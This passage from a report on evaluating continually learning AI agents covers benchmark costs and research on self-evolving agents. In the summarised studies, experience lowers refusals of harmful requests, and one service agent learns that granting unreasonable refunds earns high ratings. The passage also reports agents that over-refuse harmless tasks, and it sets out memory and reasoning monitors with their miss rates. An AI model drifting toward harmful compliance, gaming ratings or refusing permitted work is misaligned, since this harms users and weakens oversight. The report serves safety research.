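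Their poker results suggest how much this could matter. Subtracting the published gains from the rewards gives five fresh-start totals for GPT-5.4, one for each way of storing experience, ranging from 64.5 to 141.9 big blinds. Differences between the harnesses may explain part of this spread, but it is larger than any of the five poker gains or losses reported for the model, which were all under 38 big blinds. Repeating the fresh-start runs would be the simplest improvement to the benchmark.

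Even the corrected margins would show only how much the results might change if somebody ran these six streams again, not how the systems would rank on six others.

### Costs

More runs would settle some of these questions, and in Continual Learning Bench they are fairly cheap. One run through all 301 tasks cost between $7.60 and $62.80, depending on the system, and the runs with experience cost about $1,500 for all 12 systems. Reducing the margin of error on the gap between the top two systems to 1.5 points would take about 100 runs of each and cost about $6,900 in total, which is a lot to pay to separate two systems that may be equally good. Asawa and colleagues spent their budget on covering different kinds of memory, and say that testing every model with every method would have cost thousands of dollars more.

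Other tests cost far more to repeat. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so five runs at one setting would cost roughly $87,000 to $249,000. Testing people is also expensive. At the rates Epoch AI offered, a participant who used all 60 hours and earned the full bonus would receive $2,700 for a single run.

Time is the main constraint in *EdgeBench*. Three 12-hour runs on each of its 134 tasks take 4,824 hours per model, or about 200 days if done one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing bill. A lack of resources limited the 28-hour runs to four of the five models and the 72-hour runs to two, on far fewer tasks.

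Longer streams can also cost more per task. If an agent keeps its full history and each task adds 5,000 tokens, reading the history once per task takes about 25 million tokens over 100 tasks and 100 million over 200. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the amount of reading. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, which reduces the cost but doesn't change this pattern. Asawa and colleagues add that longer streams are harder for experts to check.

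An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between longer runs and more runs. Suppose each long run on EBR-bench is paired with a two-playthrough run. A budget of 120 playthroughs would cover ten pairs if the long runs had 10 playthroughs, but only six if they had 18. With the same invented spread of 3 points, the margin of error would rise from 2.8 to 3.9. The longer runs would be the better choice only if the eight extra playthroughs raised the learning score by more than about a third. Epoch AI found that they had little effect.

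## Testing systems that change after release

Repeated runs can show how much a system learns during a test, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs to know how it will behave after months of further experience. Safety testing before release relies on the system behaving similarly when people later use it. This is a reasonable assumption if every conversation starts from the same state, but if the system keeps learning, the test only measures how it behaves at the start.

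Epoch AI pointed out in July that a system able to learn unfamiliar tasks would be harder to clear before release, because it could lack a dangerous capability during testing and acquire it in use. For example, a model might fail every attempt to break into a simulated power station before release, then succeed on its fiftieth attempt after release because of its notes on the first 49. Some models now improve with practice at Epoch AI's game, so this possibility deserves more weight than it did in July, although progress at a game is only indirect evidence about cyberattacks.

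Learning might also change what a system does with the skills it already has. An office assistant that earns praise for quick work might stop asking for confirmation before it sends money. This would make it less safe without making it more capable. Several groups have measured such changes.

### Experiments on changing conduct

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let agents change in four places: their weights, notes, tools, and workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer). In the notes experiment, a programming agent running the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised its strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful software, with and without those strategies in its context.

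| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The notes came from ordinary programming work, yet they cut refusals by 45 percentage points. Successful attacks rose by only 20 points, because in a quarter of the cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

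The workflow experiment used a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, and an optimiser that adjusted the workflow over 20 rounds to solve more programming exercises. The final version generated three answers and picked one. The picking step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was sometimes the most harmful, even though nothing about this design looks dangerous.

When models changed their own weights by training on tasks they had invented, safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps in every model tested. In a simulated customer service job, by contrast, an agent with a memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then got much worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions for each check, so the size of the change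 is uncertain.

Other parts of the study provide weaker evidence. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short work histories by hand that each made a harmful shortcut look successful. Leading models then took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories. This shows that such histories can mislead a model, but not how often real work produces them. In another test, agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it unsafely in a later task 65.5% of the time. Shao and colleagues did not compare these agents with ones that wrote a new tool for the later task, which might have been just as unsafe.

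A long prompt can also make a model behave worse, whatever the prompt contains. To rule this out, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, added a control. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks and kept their weights fixed. The researchers then measured the share of harmful web-browsing tasks that each agent carried out, and repeated the test with the experience replaced by extra instructions of the same length:

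| Model | No experience | With harmless experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length made little difference, so most of the rise must come from the content of the experience. Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent can learn from records of completed tasks how to proceed, but seldom when to stop. In a related experiment, agents collected their experience beforehand, and all seven models tested became less safe on all three benchmarks.

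Part of the rise reflects better skills rather than greater willingness to do harm. The researchers examined cases in which experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In simulated household tasks, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the experience taught the agent the right output format. Such an agent may have been willing to do the harmful task all along but failed at it. The harm to people is the same, but a developer would need a different remedy.

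### Separating memory from changing work

An agent's conduct can also get worse because its work has become more difficult. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email assistant 1,867 real messages from the mailbox of one employee at Enron, an American energy company, dating from the period before the company collapsed. The assistant broke more and more rules as it went through the mailbox, but so did a version with no memory, because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

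The researchers therefore used the same 40 questions in every test. They saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions, tested each copy with those questions, and didn't let the copies store anything from the test. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory answered the same question safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registry, violation rates rose to between 30% and 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material. The rate for a design that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Summaries caused some of the violations. In one case, the memory summarized two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000.

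The researchers selected harmless questions that had led to a violation with at least one memory design in a trial run, so these percentages don't show how often an ordinary question would cause one. Randomly selected questions had lower violation rates, but these also rose as memory grew, which supports the main finding.

For *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools during earlier tasks. They searched for later safety tests that these agents would fail after such changes but unchanged agents would pass. The agents that could revise themselves failed 316 of 720 tests, while those that couldn't revise themselves failed none, largely because of how the tests were selected.

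The fairer comparison uses every version of the tests that the search produced. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). On 242 tests, only the unchanged agents failed, so learning sometimes made an agent safer. Even this comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the search kept rewriting tests to find failures by the changed agents. The changed agents also completed more of the selected tasks (47.2% against 35.7%), so a developer who looked only at performance would have approved the changes.

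All four studies used simulated work, and AI models did much of the grading. Most of the models tested are no longer current. The studies are good evidence that harmless experience can make an agent less safe, but we can't infer from them how often this happens to agents in ordinary use.

### When to test again

When a system changes after release, the obvious remedy is to repeat its safety tests. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, combines reviews at fixed dates, continuous monitoring, scheduled attempts to make the safeguards fail, and reassessment after particular events. Its suggested intervals are illustrative and not derived from data.

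The experiments suggest that retesting on fixed dates alone would work poorly. In a month, one agent might complete ten tasks and another ten thousand. Scheduling tests by experience would make more sense, but the right interval depends on how an agent's behavior changes. Zhao and colleagues retested their household agents every 20 steps and found that most of the damage came early. The service agent in Shao and colleagues' study changed suddenly, so a test at round 50 would have missed a problem that was obvious ten rounds later.

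*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that a 1% loss of safety with each update, too small for most tests to detect, would compound to about 40% after 50 updates (0.99^50 is 0.605). This is a calculation, not a measurement, and losses may not continue at a constant rate. But it shows why a developer should compare each version with the original release as well as with the previous version.

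Deployed systems need retesting both between releases and when the developer issues a new version. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that one deployed agent's performance changed when no release had been recorded. It also reports that a change in the mix of human reviewers kept a real improvement from showing in the agent's scores, so a retest needs comparable graders as well as comparable tasks.

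A stricter rule would treat every change to an agent's memory or skills as a new system. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that learns a new way to place orders while practising with pretend money. Its earlier test results no longer support letting it trade. It may continue to analyse and simulate, but a person has to approve real trades until it passes new tests. The rule is sensible for large changes, but an agent that writes a note after every task would need constant retesting, so somebody has to decide which changes require new tests.

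The retest should use tasks the system did not learn from. *DelegateEval* (2026) recommends fixing in advance the old version of the system, the experience it may learn from, the measures and the test tasks, then reporting any damage to existing abilities and any new risks along with the gains.

### Testing with experience supplied in advance

Before release, a developer can give copies of the system months of simulated work in a few days and then test them, rather than waiting for users to provide the experience. The saved memories in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study, built from streams of about 4,000 invented interactions, are a small-scale example.

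The same method works for testing dangerous skills. Suppose a model scores 10 on a test of such a skill from a fresh start, and the developer has decided not to release any model that scores 50 or more. If copies of the model score 45 after 200 practice attempts, the fresh-start score badly understated the risk, and the developer can't assume that the copies would still score below 50 after 400. The copies have to practise in isolation, and the developer should delete their notes afterwards.

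Simulated experience may leave out whatever would cause trouble in real use, such as one customer's unusual rule. Each customer's agent also builds up different notes, so after release there may be thousands of different systems to check. A developer could test a sample of them, with customers' permission, but the sample might miss the few that have changed most.

### Limits on memory and monitoring in use

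Another approach is to restrict what an agent stores or how it uses stored information. When Shao and colleagues told their programming agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, the rate of successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. That is a useful gain from one added instruction, but the rate was still far above the original 0.6%. After another model had changed its weights, training it again for safety raised one safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

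Zhao and colleagues tried storing examples of refusals. Agents with these examples carried out fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer harmless ones, because they refused too often. Retrieving fewer past experiences at a time also made agents safer. But this may make them less useful, so a developer should measure both safety and usefulness before choosing a limit.

Monitoring can catch some of the remaining violations. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught about 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% in the university registry. Judging from the published scores, roughly half of its warnings in the medical practice and 60% in the registry were false alarms.

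Das and colleagues' monitor reads the agent's written reasoning instead. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. Harmful outputs should be much rarer in real use, so most alarms would be false. If one output in 100 were harmful and the monitor performed as well as it did in the study, it would raise about 14 false alarms for each harmful output it caught. It also caught only 54.8% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

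### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly recognises the problem. It treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold, and it monitors use after release with automatic detection and human review. But the framework says only that risk assessment "may" take place after deployment, and its description of that assessment doesn't specify how much time can pass, or how much experience a system can gain, before OpenAI must test again.

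eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in February committed the company to a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes these reports as giving the models' safety profile at the time of publication.

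Regular reports are better than a single test before release, but they mainly cover the model. If a customer's agent runs on a model with fixed weights and has six months of notes, retesting the model without those notes would give roughly the same result as before and miss any effect of the notes. To cover learning during use, the reports would need to include tests of agents with realistic accumulated memories.

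### Two legal models

Regulators have faced a similar problem with medical software that developers keep retraining. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise changes to a medical device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

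For example, a program that detects strokes on brain scans might retrain on images from each hospital that uses it. The plan could require every new version to detect at least as many strokes as the original on a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. The plan couldn't let the program start diagnosing tumours, because that would be a new use. FDA guidance allows plans to cover automatic changes and changes that differ from one site to another, both of which resemble the changes a learning agent makes.

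The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must assess these systems against the Act's requirements before selling them, and again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it later learns from. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale.

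The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the product goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers assess most hiring and credit systems themselves, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes first. The FDA's model is therefore the stronger safeguard, but it requires more work from the regulator and covers only medical devices.

Both models suit changes that a provider can describe in advance, but nobody can list the notes that a general office agent will write in its first year. A provider could instead specify which files the agent may change, which tests each changed version must pass and when it must return to an earlier version. It is uncertain whether regulators would accept such limits as a description of the changes. Whether the two provisions apply also depends on a system's intended use, so an agent sold for general office work may fall outside both.

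### Fixed weights and erasable notes

Learning in use is arguably still a manageable problem. Most deployed models keep the same weights after release, so whatever they learn is in text and files that people can read. If an agent starts behaving badly, its owner can compare its notes with last month's, delete the new ones, or return it to the tested starting state. A developer who has kept the old weights can also undo a change to the weights, but it is much harder to tell from them what the model has learned.

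This is more reassuring about recovery than about detection. In Zhao and colleagues' study, each stored experience was harmless by itself, so someone checking the notes for dangerous instructions would have found nothing to remove. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes research in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent used them together. Reading the notes therefore can't replace testing the agent that uses them.

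Correcting notes can also be harder than it sounds. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes an agent that had stored several copies of a wrong answer to a question about the user's former surname. The first five records it retrieved were all copies of the error, and none contained the correction. The agent still gave the wrong answer after 30 more sessions in which its memory stayed the same. Its owner would have to find and delete every copy.

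Erasing all of the agent's notes avoids that search but also removes useful lessons, so an owner who relies on them may put it off. Erasing the notes also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending a confidential file or installing a faulty tool on another computer. An owner can limit the first problem by saving a dated copy of the notes whenever the agent passes a safety test, and the second by requiring approval for irreversible actions.
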